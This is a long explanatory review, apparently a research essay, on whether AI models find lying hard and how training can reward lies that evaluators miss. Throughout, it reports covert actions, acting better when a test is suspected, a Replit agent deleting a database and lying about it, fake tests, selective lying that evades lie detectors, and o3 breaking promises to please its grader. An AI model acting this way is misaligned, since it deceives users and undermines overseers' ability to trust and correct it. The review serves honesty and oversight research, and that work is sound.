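They counted *covert actions*, in which a model strategically hides or leaves out important information. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The researchers had designed the scenarios to tempt the models, so these rates do not describe everyday use. A model can evidently acquire a strong reluctance to deceive, but this reluctance came from training aimed at deception, so it does not show that a model would be reluctant simply because people are.

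Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. When a model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test, the researchers had it reason again until no such remark appeared. The rate of covert actions rose from 13% to 24%. When they inserted such remarks into reasoning that had none, the rate fell from 24% to 18%. The effects are moderate, and Hobbhahn acknowledged that the experiments have limitations. Still, the pattern is similar to that of the commenter who found lying easy except when unsure of getting away with it.

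Reputation gives people a practical reason to be careful about lying. The NESS (2025), a science blog, notes that people are intensely social and that lying and cheating can be very efficient ways for them to get what they want. But a person who lies to colleagues usually has to keep working with them. A chatbot typically has no history with its user and, unless the developer has added a memory, keeps nothing from the conversation afterwards.

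Hobbhahn recounts a case in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a user's entire production database and then lied about it. Replit's chief executive apologised publicly, and the incident damaged the company's reputation. The company can retrain or replace its model, which is about as close as a model comes to suffering the consequences of a lie, but developers can respond only to lies that someone discovers.

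Finally, people who lie may worry that their voice or face will give them away. A model that writes text has no voice or face to control, though people detect lies about as well from a transcript as they do when they can see and hear the speaker.

### What models learn from human liars

Even if these causes do not carry over, a model could still learn human honesty, or human clumsiness at lying, from its training text. Much of that text is presumably sincere, but it also includes novels about swindlers, court records, advice on bluffing and many actual lies. To predict what a swindler in a novel will say next, a model has to track what the swindler knows, what the victim believes and which false story the victim has already heard. It can learn to do this without any tendency to lie to its users.

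The text also leaves out most of the effort of lying. A novelist may spend a week working out a convincing lie, but the model is trained only on the finished sentence. A lie in a letter carries no record of the writer's hesitation or racing heart. A model that copies what people write may therefore reproduce their lies without the difficulty they had in telling them.

According to one argument, a deceptive model is much more likely to reuse what it learned from human liars than to develop the skill from nothing. Long-running deception is complicated, because the deceiver has to invent plausible falsehoods, anticipate what the victim will think and keep the false story separate from the truth. Training tends to find simpler solutions first, and reusing learned abilities is simpler than developing new ones.

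On this account, a model learns from examples how to deceive during the first stage of training, when it only predicts text, but it gains no reason to deceive its developers. A model that imitated text while secretly pursuing another goal would be more complicated than one that simply imitated text, and would score no better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is riskier because its rewards are less frequent and less accurate.

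Suppose hurried raters give slightly higher scores to subtle flattery. The model may have learned from human writing that flattery and deceit tend to go together, so rewarding flattery could also strengthen deceit. Because the model already knows how to do both, training could quickly favour a version that only pretends to be honest.

The same argument suggests a way to detect this. The parts of the network that represent human deceit form during the first stage of training, when the model has no reason to hide them. Researchers could find these parts by comparing the model's internal activity on passages that call for a liar's words with its activity on passages that call for an honest person's. They would then save copies of the model at unpredictable moments during later training and check the same parts in each copy.

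Their activity should fall as the model becomes an honest assistant, except when someone asks it to play a liar or discuss lying. If the activity rises during ordinary answers, the developers should throw away that training run, rethink the rewards and start again. Trying to remove the activity from the existing model would be risky, because it might only teach the model to deceive in ways the check can't detect.

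The plan works only if researchers can reliably identify these parts and the model reuses them. But a false answer may survive training simply because raters liked it, without the model representing it as a deception. That may be why the detector Wen and colleagues tried on their trained model failed.

### Whether a model disguises lies as badly as people do

If a model had picked up people's clumsiness at lying from their writing, it should be no better than they are at making a lie look true. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*. They gave people and Llama 3.3, an open model, truthful and deceptive accounts of everyday events, and had them reword each account so that a lie would read as true or a truth as a lie, while keeping its meaning.

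The judge was a classifier that told truthful accounts from deceptive ones with 78% accuracy. The researchers used only accounts it had classified correctly and with high confidence. People and the model each had up to ten attempts at an account, with feedback after each attempt.

| Share of attempts that changed the classifier's verdict | People | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Lies made to read as true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
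| Truths made to read as lies | 52.2% | 4.2% |

(An "attempt" here means the whole series of up to ten versions.)

The model was far better than people at the task a liar cares about, and it reached its best result sooner, after an average of 2.4 versions compared with 4.2 for people. People were far better at the opposite task, which a liar rarely needs.

Pfründer and colleagues conclude that people have a working sense of how lies differ from truths and can make an account sound more truthful or more deceptive, even though they describe the differences poorly when asked. The model's versions sounded more truthful whatever the instruction. The researchers suggest that training for honesty may have left the model without a good representation of how deceptive accounts sound. It would be odd if honesty training made lies more convincing, and the experiment did not test this explanation.

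Part of the model's success did not come from trying to deceive. In a further run, the instructions asked only for a rewording and did not mention deception, and the classifier still labeled 35.4% of the lies as true after the model's first rewrite. With the deceptive instruction, the figure was 53.8%. The model's ordinary writing evidently looked truthful to this classifier. Some of the change in labels may also reflect chance, because the researchers had picked accounts on which the classifier was unusually confident.

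The judge was a single classifier, so the 90.6% figure does not measure how many of the lies people would have believed. Human readers might find the model's polished wording less convincing than the classifier did, and Pfründer and colleagues propose repeating the experiment with human judges. The model was also rewording existing accounts, so it did not have to invent a lie, answer questions about it or contradict anything it believed. The experiment shows that a model's lies need not look clumsy in writing, but it did not test whether the model could keep up a lie under questioning, which is a different skill.

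### Lying once and lying every time

Models have often been poor at keeping up a deception. In the online discussion *It's really difficult to get AIs to be dishonest or evil*, one user says the coding tool Claude Code produced fake tests and then seemed surprised and embarrassed when the user pointed this out. The user compares it to a bored student trying to get away with cheating. In ordinary chats, the user saw only occasional false statements that looked like confusion. This is one person's impression, but it resembles the misleading work reports Redwood Research described, where the model usually admitted the gap as soon as someone asked.

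Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, said in a 2023 interview with the podcast AXRP that a system that lies only sometimes, and admits it when asked, is not a very effective deceiver. He worried about systems that "lie super consistently", so that questioning reveals no contradictions. He thought lying this consistently is "not that easy", and he wanted research on overseeing models and understanding their internal workings to make it much harder.

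Any deceiver, human or not, has to keep its statements consistent with each other and with the facts that others can check. Because this difficulty is part of the task itself, it is a better reason to hope that a model would find lying hard than the fact that people do.

But Leike did not think anyone knew how hard the task was for a model. He proposed to find out by training a model to lie consistently and recording how much help it needed. The model's secret goal would be harmless, such as persuading someone to say a certain catchphrase or running a computer command that does nothing. He compared this to hiring someone to test a building's security whose only task is to get inside and shake your hand. If the model needed many hints and other help, developers would have some evidence that they were still far from a dangerous liar.

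Apollo and OpenAI later ran a related experiment. They trained a model to secretly sabotage GPT-5, the name that models expected their successor to have, and then gave it the training against covert actions. The Cognitive Revolution, citing Hobbhahn, reports that the model then pursued the sabotage much less. When it did, it tended to act openly, announcing the goal and what it had done. But the researchers had not taught the model to resist the second round of training, and Hobbhahn called these conditions generous.

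Leike's standard also applies mainly to a model that has to deceive its developers for a long time. A single lie may harm someone who asks one question about a drug dose and acts on the answer, even if the model would have told the next user the truth or confessed if asked.

### Difficulties that only models face

A human suspect remembers the last interview and can repeat the same story, but a developer can put one question to many separate copies of a model, none of which has access to the others' answers. If each copy independently tells the same lie 99% of the time, the chance that all of 500 copies tell it is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. The developer is almost certain to see at least one different answer.

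Varying answers across copies of a model are only a clue that it is lying, since an honest model's answers also vary when it is unsure. The copies are not fully independent because they run on the same network, so they may arrive at the same false story without communicating, whereas human accomplices usually have to agree on one beforehand. A thousand copies could easily all deny having a secret goal, but if they had to explain where some missing money went, they would have to invent a thousand matching explanations.

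Developers can also go back to an earlier point in a conversation, change one detail and run the model again, which nobody could do with a person. The model does not remember the first run, so it cannot adjust its story to match what it said before. The experiment with remarks about testing worked roughly like this.

A model's written reasoning can be even more revealing. Hobbhahn's team read thousands of records by hand and confirmed a case of deception only when the reasoning made it clear. In one case, the model wrote, "But we may choose to lie." Human liars do not usually provide a written record of their reasoning. However, the model's reasoning sometimes ran to several pages for a simple task and used words such as "disclaim illusions" in ways that nobody fully understood. Hobbhahn expected such reasoning to become harder to read as training continued.

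Lying is also difficult for a model because any conversation might be a test. Cold Takes reports Cotra's view that staged temptations would deter some misbehaviour, because a model could not always tell a real opportunity from a "sting operation". She doubts they would deter all of it. For example, a model might discover a security flaw using knowledge of computer hardware that no human has, and could then be fairly sure that nobody had planted the flaw as a trap.

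All these difficulties are greatest when a model lies to its developer, who can run copies of it, repeat conversations and inspect its reasoning. An ordinary user can ask the same question again in a new conversation, but most people read one answer and move on. A model could therefore deceive users easily even if it had difficulty deceiving its developer.

### Honesty between AI systems

Some AI systems may even turn out to be more honest than the comparison with people would imply. In the same interview, Hobbhahn suggested that AI systems dealing with one another might settle into a stable pattern of behaviour (an *equilibrium*) with much less deception than there is between people. People find it mentally taxing to check claims and may have forgotten a deception six months later. An AI system could check far more claims, record every time another system deceived it and punish the deceiver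 more severely.

Suppose a successful lie gains the liar 10 points and a discovered one loses 40. Lying is worthwhile on average only if the chance of discovery is below 20%, because at 20% the expected gain (0.8 × 10) equals the expected loss (0.2 × 40). If better records raise the loss from discovery to 90 points, the chance of discovery has to be below 10%. Easier checking also makes discovery more likely, so both changes make lying less worthwhile.

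This works only for claims that the other system can check, and only if the deceiver cannot easily return under a new name. Hobbhahn hoped people could design the equilibrium, but did not predict that it would arise by itself. He expected models that work on longer tasks to learn that money and computing power are useful for almost anything, and that deception is one way to get them.

His suggestion is also about how AI systems treat each other. Two systems might be honest with each other and still both mislead a person, who doesn't have time to check every claim and can't remember every past deception. The person would benefit only if one system checked the other's claims for them and honestly reported what it found.

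## When training rewards a lie that the evaluator misses

Hobbhahn's suggestion about AI systems that punish each other's lies is based on comparing what a liar gains with what it risks. The same comparison applies to training, except that a model also gets some reward for an honest answer.

### The condition under which a lie pays

Suppose a model has failed to finish a task and has to report on its work. Let *u* be the reward for a false report that the evaluator believes, *h* the reward for an honest report, and *c* the penalty for a lie that the evaluator catches. If the evaluator catches a lie with probability *d*, lying earns on average

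(1 − *d*) × *u* − *d* × *c*

Lying pays when this is more than *h*, which happens when

*d* < (*u* − *h*) / (*u* + *c*)

Suppose a successful lie earns 1 point and an honest admission of failure earns 0.4. If a caught lie earns nothing (*c* = 0), lying earns more on average than admitting failure unless the evaluator catches at least 60% of lies. If a caught lie loses a point (*c* = 1), the threshold falls to 30%. For comparison, the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' reading experiments caught 30 to 35% of the trained model's wrong answers.

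A developer can also lower the threshold by rewarding honesty more. If evaluators gave an honest admission of failure 0.8 instead of 0.4, and again subtracted one point for a caught lie, lying would earn a higher average reward only when they caught fewer than 10% of lies.

Evaluators sometimes accuse an honest model of lying, which makes harsher penalties less effective. If evaluators catch 10% of lies and never make false accusations, the penalty has to be 5 points to make lying unprofitable. If they also wrongly punish 5% of honest answers, the penalty has to be more than 10 points, because raising it makes honesty less rewarding too. However large the penalty, the detection rate needed to make lying unprofitable can't fall below 5%, the rate of false accusations.

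### Lying only where detection is rare

The formula uses a single detection rate, but evaluators catch some lies far more easily than others. Suppose they catch 90% of lies on half the questions and 10% on the other half, and the penalty is still one point. They catch 50% on average, which is above the 30% threshold, so a developer who looked only at the average would conclude that training favors honesty.

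| Strategy | Reward where evaluators catch 90% of lies | Reward where they catch 10% | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Always lie | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Lie only where detection is rare | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Honesty gets more reward than constant lying, but lying only on questions where detection is rare gets more than either. To benefit, the model has to guess which questions those are, and with these numbers its guesses that detection is rare have to be right more than 75% of the time. This may not be hard if the two kinds of question differ as plainly as arithmetic and career advice.

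Selective lying also makes the developer's records look better than they should. If a model lies in all 100 of its answers, evaluators catch 50 of the lies. If training turns it into a selective liar, it tells 50 lies and evaluators catch 5. The number of caught lies falls by 90%, although the total falls by only half.

### Random and systematic errors

Two evaluators can each miss 30% of lies and still have very different effects on a model. One gets tired and misses lies at random. Any lie then has a 70% chance of being caught, so with a one-point penalty, lying never raises the model's expected reward. The other misses every lie on certain subjects, which make up 30% of all lies, and catches the rest. A model that learns which subjects these are can lie about them without being caught.

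Random errors are also easier to correct than shared misconceptions. If nine evaluators each independently miss 30% of lies, a majority vote misses only about 10%, but if they share a misconception, they will all miss the same lies. Training can still reward lying if random errors are frequent enough to bring detection below the threshold everywhere. A developer can at least measure how frequent they are by planting known lies among the answers, but this cannot reveal a misconception that the developer shares.

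### Cotra's argument about training on approval

Cotra's long essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* is largely about systematic errors. She imagines a company called Magma that trains a very capable model, Alex, on many kinds of tasks. Much of Alex's reward depends on how good its behaviour looks to people. Cotra assumes that Magma takes only the most obvious safety precautions. She does not necessarily expect this of real companies, but she wants to know what would happen without better precautions.

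In Cotra's scenario, Magma tries to reward honesty by giving Alex a high score when evaluators believe it answered truthfully and a low one when they believe it didn't. Because the score depends on what the evaluators believe, Cotra argues that a model which understands people well will find many cases where a dishonest answer scores higher. It can exaggerate how hard it worked or agree with the evaluator's politics. It can also improve the results people notice at the expense of those they don't, for example by making a supply chain cheaper to run from day to day but more likely to fail in a crisis. She calls the general strategy of doing whatever scores best, while knowingly disregarding what the developers intended, "playing the training game".

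In her most awkward case for a developer, the evaluator is wrong about the facts. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, she writes, Alex would probably have received more reward for hiding what it knew about the solar system than for reporting it. She thinks it would be very surprising if today's developers had no similar errors.

Here the evaluator misses the lie and also punishes the honest answer. If Alex loses a point for telling the truth (*h* = −1) and the same for a detected lie, the threshold rises to 100%. Lying then scores better on average unless the evaluator catches every lie, and an evaluator who believes the falsehood will catch none. More careful evaluation may not help, because a careful evaluator with a false belief will punish the truth more reliably.

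Several obvious remedies run into the same difficulty. Magma could have well-informed people judge how Alex talks to less informed ones, so that Alex gets no reward for telling flat-earthers what they want to hear. In the appendices on Cold Takes, Cotra takes this idea to a deliberately silly extreme. Sixth-graders judge Alex's honesty towards third-graders, ninth-graders judge its honesty towards sixth-graders, and so on, in the hope that Alex learns always to expect a wiser judge. Cotra argues that Alex would know the series has to end, and could aim to satisfy the best-informed judges Magma can hire.

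Magma could also use evaluators from many backgrounds, so that their errors cancel out. Cotra expects this to prevent some dishonesty, because Alex would often be unsure who was judging it. But nearly everyone shares some weaknesses, such as a liking for flattery. Requiring Alex to justify its claims should work well in mathematics and physics, where a proof or demonstration can settle a question. It should work much less well in economics or policy, where even a rigorous study can support several conclusions.

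Cotra does not think white lies told during training would do much damage in themselves, and she points out that students and advertisers do this kind of thing all the time. She worries that a strategy learned this way would lead the model to seize control of its own rewards once people could no longer supervise it. That prediction depends on many further assumptions about how capable the model is and how much control people give it, whereas her claim that imperfect approval sometimes rewards dishonesty requires only that evaluators have predictable weaknesses.

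### A deployed model that learned to flatter

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the best-known case of a deployed model becoming more flattering after its developer added users' approval to the training rewards. In the terms used above, a user's thumbs-up is *u*, and *d* is the chance that the user notices the flattery and marks it down. A person who enjoys a compliment has little reason to investigate it, so *d* is probably low. An honest reply that a business plan is poor may well earn a thumbs-down.

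The flattery misled the same users who were judging the model, so their ratings could hardly have revealed the problem. The testers who felt that something was slightly off were not asking for advice about their own lives, which may have made them harder to win over with compliments.

The case is weaker evidence about lying, because nobody has shown that the model judged the plans it praised to be bad. It does show that a developer can add a reward for approval, along with other changes, and get a flattering model that does well on the developer's usual tests.

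### From an incentive to a behaviour

A model may not learn to tell a lie even if the lie would score higher. Cotra explicitly uses "incentive" to mean only that one pattern of behaviour would score higher than another. She treats whether training would find that pattern as a separate question.

She expects that it would. People who hope otherwise, she argues, are betting that training is powerful enough to produce a brilliant scientist but too weak to find a strategy that consistently scores better than honesty. She sees no reason to expect training's flaws to be the ones that suit its developers. She would have more confidence in researchers' predictions that a model will stay honest when lying earns more reward if they could repeatedly predict similar failures of training in different areas. For example, they could show that a model can recognise red objects, reward it for using that ability,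 and correctly predict that it would do some other particular thing instead, such as approach purple objects.

This standard is demanding, and someone who doubts her argument might fairly ask her to meet a similar one. She has not shown that training reliably finds every strategy that scores better.

Training might not reward such a lie, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model actually does. If training involves 50,000 answers and the model would try a certain lie once in a million, there is about a 95% chance that the lie never appears and so is never rewarded. Cotra replies on Cold Takes that trying something once, even as an experiment, reinforces whatever inclination led the model to try it, unless someone penalises it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she and the host, Rob Wiblin, discuss a model that runs a small business and is rewarded for making money. If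 it experiments with theft, covers this up and gets a high rating, training will make it more likely to steal again.

A lie's initial rarity may affect when it becomes common more than whether it does. Suppose that each round of training multiplies the odds of a lie by 1.5. A lie that starts in one of every 10,000 answers takes about 23 rounds to become as common as the truth, and one that starts in one of every million takes about 34. This assumes that the lie occurs often enough for training to act on it. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* uses a simplified model to study how a model's traits before reinforcement learning affect the outcome, and it illustrates a similar "rich-get-richer" dynamic.

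A related objection is that training changes a model in small steps, so a model might have to lie clumsily before it could lie well. Evaluators would catch and penalise the clumsy lies, and the model would never learn to tell better ones. The objection seems plausible for elaborate deceptions but is weaker for subjects on which evaluators miss even clumsy lies. A model trained on a great deal of human writing also may not start out clumsy.

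Wiblin raises the objection that honesty is simpler to learn, and Cotra replies that evaluators will sometimes reward a lie by accident. For example, a model could produce better code by secretly using more computing power than its budget allows and charging it to another team. Even if evaluators somehow caught every such lie, honesty and playing the training game would earn equally full marks, and Cotra guesses that the training game would still be the more likely outcome.

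It is an open question how often evaluators can miss a lie before training makes a model dishonest, and Cotra describes two views. Some people think that rewarding a lie even once in 10,000 times gives a dishonest model an advantage that training will reinforce. Others think a model could still learn honesty as a general habit, as most children do, if evaluators usually catch its lies.

The small size of the advantage supports the second view, at least when gaps are that rare. With the rewards used above, a model that lied on one question in 10,000 and was never caught would average 0.40006 instead of 0.4, a difference that random variation in the scores could easily hide. But if the dangerous questions resemble one another, the model may still learn to lie on them despite the small average difference, because each successful lie strengthens its tendency to lie on similar questions.

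The two views also disagree about what happens when evaluators catch a lie. Cotra gives the example of a model that is supposed to write a program but copies the answers to the tests into its code. It gets a reward, but someone later notices and changes the reward to a penalty, and the model then writes the program properly. It may have become less inclined to cheat, or more careful about when to cheat, and either change would produce the same behaviour. Wiblin finds it perverse that punishing a behaviour would make a model better at it, since reinforcement learning normally brings a model closer to what its trainers want. Cotra agrees that the trainers see more of what they want, but says they can't tell from this which change produced it.

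### Training with a judge who is wrong about fruit

In 2023 Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues built a small version of the mistaken evaluator. They used short passages with questions whose answers were in the text, and had GPT-4 write extra ones about fruit. They reversed the correct labels on all the fruit questions, then trained a language model on the data to act as judge. The judge was reliable on other subjects but systematically wrong about fruit.

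They trained several models to give answers that this judge would call true, varying the share of fruit questions in the training set from none to all. The models learned to answer fruit questions falsely, and when the training set was mixed, the larger models answered most other questions truthfully. GPT-3.5 scored about equally well with the judge whether 25%, 50% or 75% of its training questions were about fruit, while a much smaller model scored far better with 75% than with 25%. The larger model needed fewer examples to learn which questions the judge got wrong.

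To find out whether these falsehoods were lies, the researchers changed the passage. The trained GPT-3.5 said that apples have a lot of potassium when the passage said they have little, and denied it when the passage said they have a lot. The model must have used the passage to keep contradicting it, which the researchers take to mean that it did not believe its answers. When the passage said that apples are round, the model called them square. It said yes when asked if it was sure, although the researchers had not trained it to defend its answers.

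The evidence about the model's beliefs consists of selected examples, and some of it is mixed. After the model kept answering that bananas are green, it did not suggest a banana to a girl who liked yellow, but it did suggest one to an artist who wanted a splash of yellow in a painting.

The setting was also unusually favourable to lying. The judge was wrong about every fruit question and never rewarded the truth, so the models may have learned only to reverse their answers about fruit, without anything like a wish to deceive. Some of them learned by copying answers that the judge had approved, so they did not have to discover the falsehoods themselves. Showing the models two correct examples about other subjects also made them more truthful. For a Llama 2 model trained only on fruit questions, the share of true answers rose from 15% to 48%. The habit therefore does not look very deep, though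 the improvement was smaller for GPT-3.5, from 13% to 27%.

### Training with a lie detector in the loop

A developer might give evaluators an automated lie detector to help them catch lies they would otherwise miss, but the model may learn to tell lies the detector misses too. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested when this happens and when the model becomes honest instead.

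The researchers built a set of about 65,000 examples, each with background information, a question, a true answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has mistakenly recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened recently. The deceptive answer says no and mentions that usage is up 12%. The detector used the internal activity of the original model, an open model with eight billion parameters, to flag answers that looked deceptive.

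The researchers simulated the evaluators instead of hiring people. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, a true answer 1 point and a detected lie −1. These values determined how often the evaluators preferred each answer. They chose an undetected lie over the truth about 73% of the time, and the formula in the paper implies that they chose a detected lie over the truth about 12% of the time. The researchers then trained a reward model on these choices.

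By the condition derived earlier, lying should increase a model's expected reward only if the detector catches less than a third of lies, since (2 − 1) / (2 + 1) = 1/3. But some of the models lied almost constantly when the detector caught far more than a third.

| How the model learned | Share of lies the detector caught in the training data | Share of the trained model's answers that were lies |
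|---|---|---|
| From scores on answers it wrote itself | 95% | 8% |
| From scores on answers it wrote itself | 57% | 93% |
| From a fixed set of answer pairs | 82% | 15% |

With the first method, which lets a model try many answers and reinforces the ones that score best, lying rose sharply once the detector caught less than about 70 to 75% of lies. The 57% in the table is an average over lies that other models wrote, but the trained model had learned to tell lies of a kind the detector missed. Nearly all of them scored too low to raise an alarm, so *d* for those lies was close to zero, well under the one-third threshold. This is a slightly different form of selective lying, in which the model chose which lies to tell instead of which questions to lie about.

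Models that learned only from fixed pairs of answers lied less than 25% of the time at realistic levels of detector accuracy. Cundy and Gleave think this is because the models could not experiment to find out which lies the detector would miss. The result supports the objection that a model has to try a lie before training can reward it.

The third influence was a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which its developers had already trained to be honest. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty reduced lying towards zero, but with a weak penalty, about 90% of answers were lies that the detector missed. When the detector caught about 90% of lies, the strength of the penalty mattered much less.

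The 95% result also bears on the disagreement about slack. The detector still missed one lie in 20, and those lies earned the highest reward, yet only 8% of the model's answers were lies. A miss rate far above one in 10,000 did not make this model lie habitually. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the reward model's training data contained too few successful lies for it to learn that they scored well. If so, the incentive to lie remained, and better training might lead the model to act on it. When they used a more powerful reward model with access to the true scores, the trained models generally lied more at the same level of detection.

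They therefore expected that undetected lies might become either more or less common in larger models. Detectors work better on larger models, but larger reward models also learn more from a few examples. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, repeated the experiment on models with between 600 million and 405 billion parameters. The results were mostly encouraging. With a detector that caught 99% of the lies in the training data, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. The trend was robust when the detector caught at least 80% of lies, though the researchers could run few experiments on the largest model.

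Still, 14% is one answer in seven, even though the detector used in training missed only one lie in 100. The figure may overstate the failure, because the researchers counted a lie as detected only if the detector was at least 99.9% confident. The more sensitive setting used in training might have caught some of the lies they counted as missed.

The improvement came even though, with weaker detectors, larger reward models became better at recognising undetected lies and scoring them above the truth, as Cundy and Gleave had feared. According to Hollinsworth and colleagues, this was offset because the larger models were more honest before reinforcement learning began and the researchers kept every model close to its starting point. A developer who lets training move a model much further may not get the same protection.

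False alarms are the main practical limit. They were rare when the detector and the model learned from the same kind of data. But when the researchers used a detector trained on MASK, the honesty test described earlier, on these conversations, it flagged more than 30% of the true answers from Qwen models while catching 90% of lies. In the version of the method that uses expensive expert evaluators, each false alarm wastes an expert's time. A cheaper version penalises everything the detector flags, including honest answers. It produced about as much undetected lying as the expensive version, roughly 10 to 20% when the detector caught at least 90% of lies, even though penalising honest answers should in principle make lying more attractive.

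Both studies make the task simpler than it would be in practice. Every comparison paired a true answer with a deceptive one, and every lie contradicted something written in the conversation. In ordinary training, most pairs of answers differ in many other ways, and the conversation may not contain the background needed to expose a lie.

### Models that side with their grader

The models in these experiments did not need any knowledge of who was judging them. Cotra's argument concerns a model that has this knowledge and uses it, which is much harder to observe. If the *grader*, the automated process that scores a model's answers, rewards what the developers want, a model whose goal is to do what they want will behave identically to one whose only goal is a high score.

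Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and in the other, the reverse is true. They then gave both copies a programming task in which the model had explicitly promised its supervisor to be honest but could complete the work only by breaking the promise. They didn't tell the models about the grader directly because models sometimes recognise that as a test. In one example, a model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that.

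The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that focused on capability and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when documents stated that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
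| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two conditions grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version broke promises about as often before it read any documents, so the 87% does not mean that the documents taught it to do so. Its behaviour changed because it learned that the grader valued honesty.

The researchers' other tests make it less likely that later versions simply absorb the documents more thoroughly. They gave the models documents about harmless preferences in programming style, such as which kind of quotation mark to use, and attributed the preferences to different parties. Across 14 programming evaluations, later versions sided increasingly with the grader against users or developers. When the documents described a disagreement that did not involve the grader, the results changed comparatively little during training.

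Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to cheat on tests for a higher score. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preferences by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. Learning to cheat in one specific way seems to have made the model more reward-seeking in general.

Reading a model's written reasoning would have caught only some of this behaviour. In tests designed to reveal it, two versions of o3 took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42% of cases but reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30 to 32%.

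These findings are the closest evidence so far, in a leading company's model, for the strategy Cotra described in 2022. They come from unfinished versions of an old model, without the safety training a released model would have had. The documents told the models what the grader liked, and the models acted accordingly, so the findings do not directly measure lies that an evaluator misses. The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A developer whose grader can recognise honesty might therefore get honest behaviour from such a model, at least while the model believes the grader is judging it.

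The effect may not be universal either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce it on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This was a project for a training course, and Olmo's training differed from o3's, so the result does not refute the original finding, but it counts against the idea that any reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks will produce a model that cares about its grader.

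### Why a habit of pleasing the grader could spread

The difference between o3 and Olmo raises the question of which kinds of training favour this habit. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework is meant to let researchers test by measurement what they have so far mostly argued in words. *Physics of RL* uses a deliberately simple mathematical model to study when reward-seeking emerges, and presents the hypothesis that more varied training makes it more likely.

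Varied training could favor a general strategy, such as working out what the grader wants and providing it, over tricks that work on only one kind of task. If 10,000 practice answers are spread evenly over 10 kinds of task, the model gets 1,000 chances to learn a trick that works on only one of them. If they are spread over 1,000 kinds, it gets 10. In both cases, it gets 10,000 chances to learn the general strategy. In the simplified model of *Physics of RL*, sufficiently varied training can make reasoning about reward dominant by the end, even if it is very unlikely at the start.

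Training a model on many different tasks makes it more useful and less likely to depend on narrow tricks. Some people have also proposed varied training as a protection against dishonesty, arguing that it would stop a model from learning the quirks of one group of evaluators. Cotra warned on Cold Takes that variety could make the problem worse, because working out how to maximise reward becomes more useful the less each task resembles the last.

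But honesty is a general strategy too. A model that always tries to do what the user wants gets the same 10,000 chances to learn from success, and it earns as much reward as a reward-seeking model wherever the grader judges correctly. Variety by itself favours both over narrow tricks. The reward-seeking model earns more on tasks where the grader scores a convincing falsehood above the truth, and a developer who adds new kinds of task without checking how well the grader judges them may be adding more of those.

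## What helps evaluators tell true answers from convincing false ones

To stop training from rewarding convincing falsehoods, developers can help evaluators catch more of them. Familiar ways to help include giving evaluators more time or a specialist's opinion. Much of the recent research concerns *scalable oversight*, the use of AI models to help people judge work they could not judge reliably alone.

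### More time, expertise and sources

In an experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who had the full source article accepted far fewer wrong answers than people who had only an AI explanation. But the people with the article knew which source to check. An evaluator searching the open web must first find the right source and understand it.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 106 freelancers in Britain this harder task. Each answered 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They made a first guess, read an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was right "most of the time", then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Their final answers were correct 74% of the time. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so they would have done about as well by accepting all its answers.

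The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer when it was wrong, even in the second wave of the study, when each correct answer earned a $15 bonus. Recchia and colleagues blame confirmation bias, people's tendency to favour information that supports what they already believe. A long wrong answer usually contains some true claims, and a person who confirms one of them may trust the conclusion more.

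Half of the freelancers also received a list of suggested research questions written by GPT-4. This did not help, perhaps because experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to be useful. Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but two of them scored 88% and 90%, higher than all 106 people in the main study, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to prove much, but seeing GPT-4's answer first may have moved the scores of both strong and weak researchers closer to GPT-4's own 75%.

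Questioning the model is another way to use extra time. In a separate experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people chat with an older OpenAI model about four questions, knowing that it was sometimes wrong. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the model's own 75%. In 72 conversations, people reached the right answer even though the model had originally got it wrong. In 40 of these, they caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. In another 20, the model gave the right answer this time. Catching contradictions would not work against a model that kept its lies consistent.

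*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, found that an AI assistant helped people check facts in AI answers more accurately. People relied on the assistant too much when it displayed its verdict, confidence and explanation, but trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence.

Expertise helps if it covers the point at issue. In the AXRP interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike described early experiments in which people who could not program looked for faults in code with an AI's help. He said they "didn't even know how to ask the right questions". But experts are scarce, expensive and sometimes wrong, and the Redwood Research author was misled about projects in their own field.

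### Critic models and planted flaws

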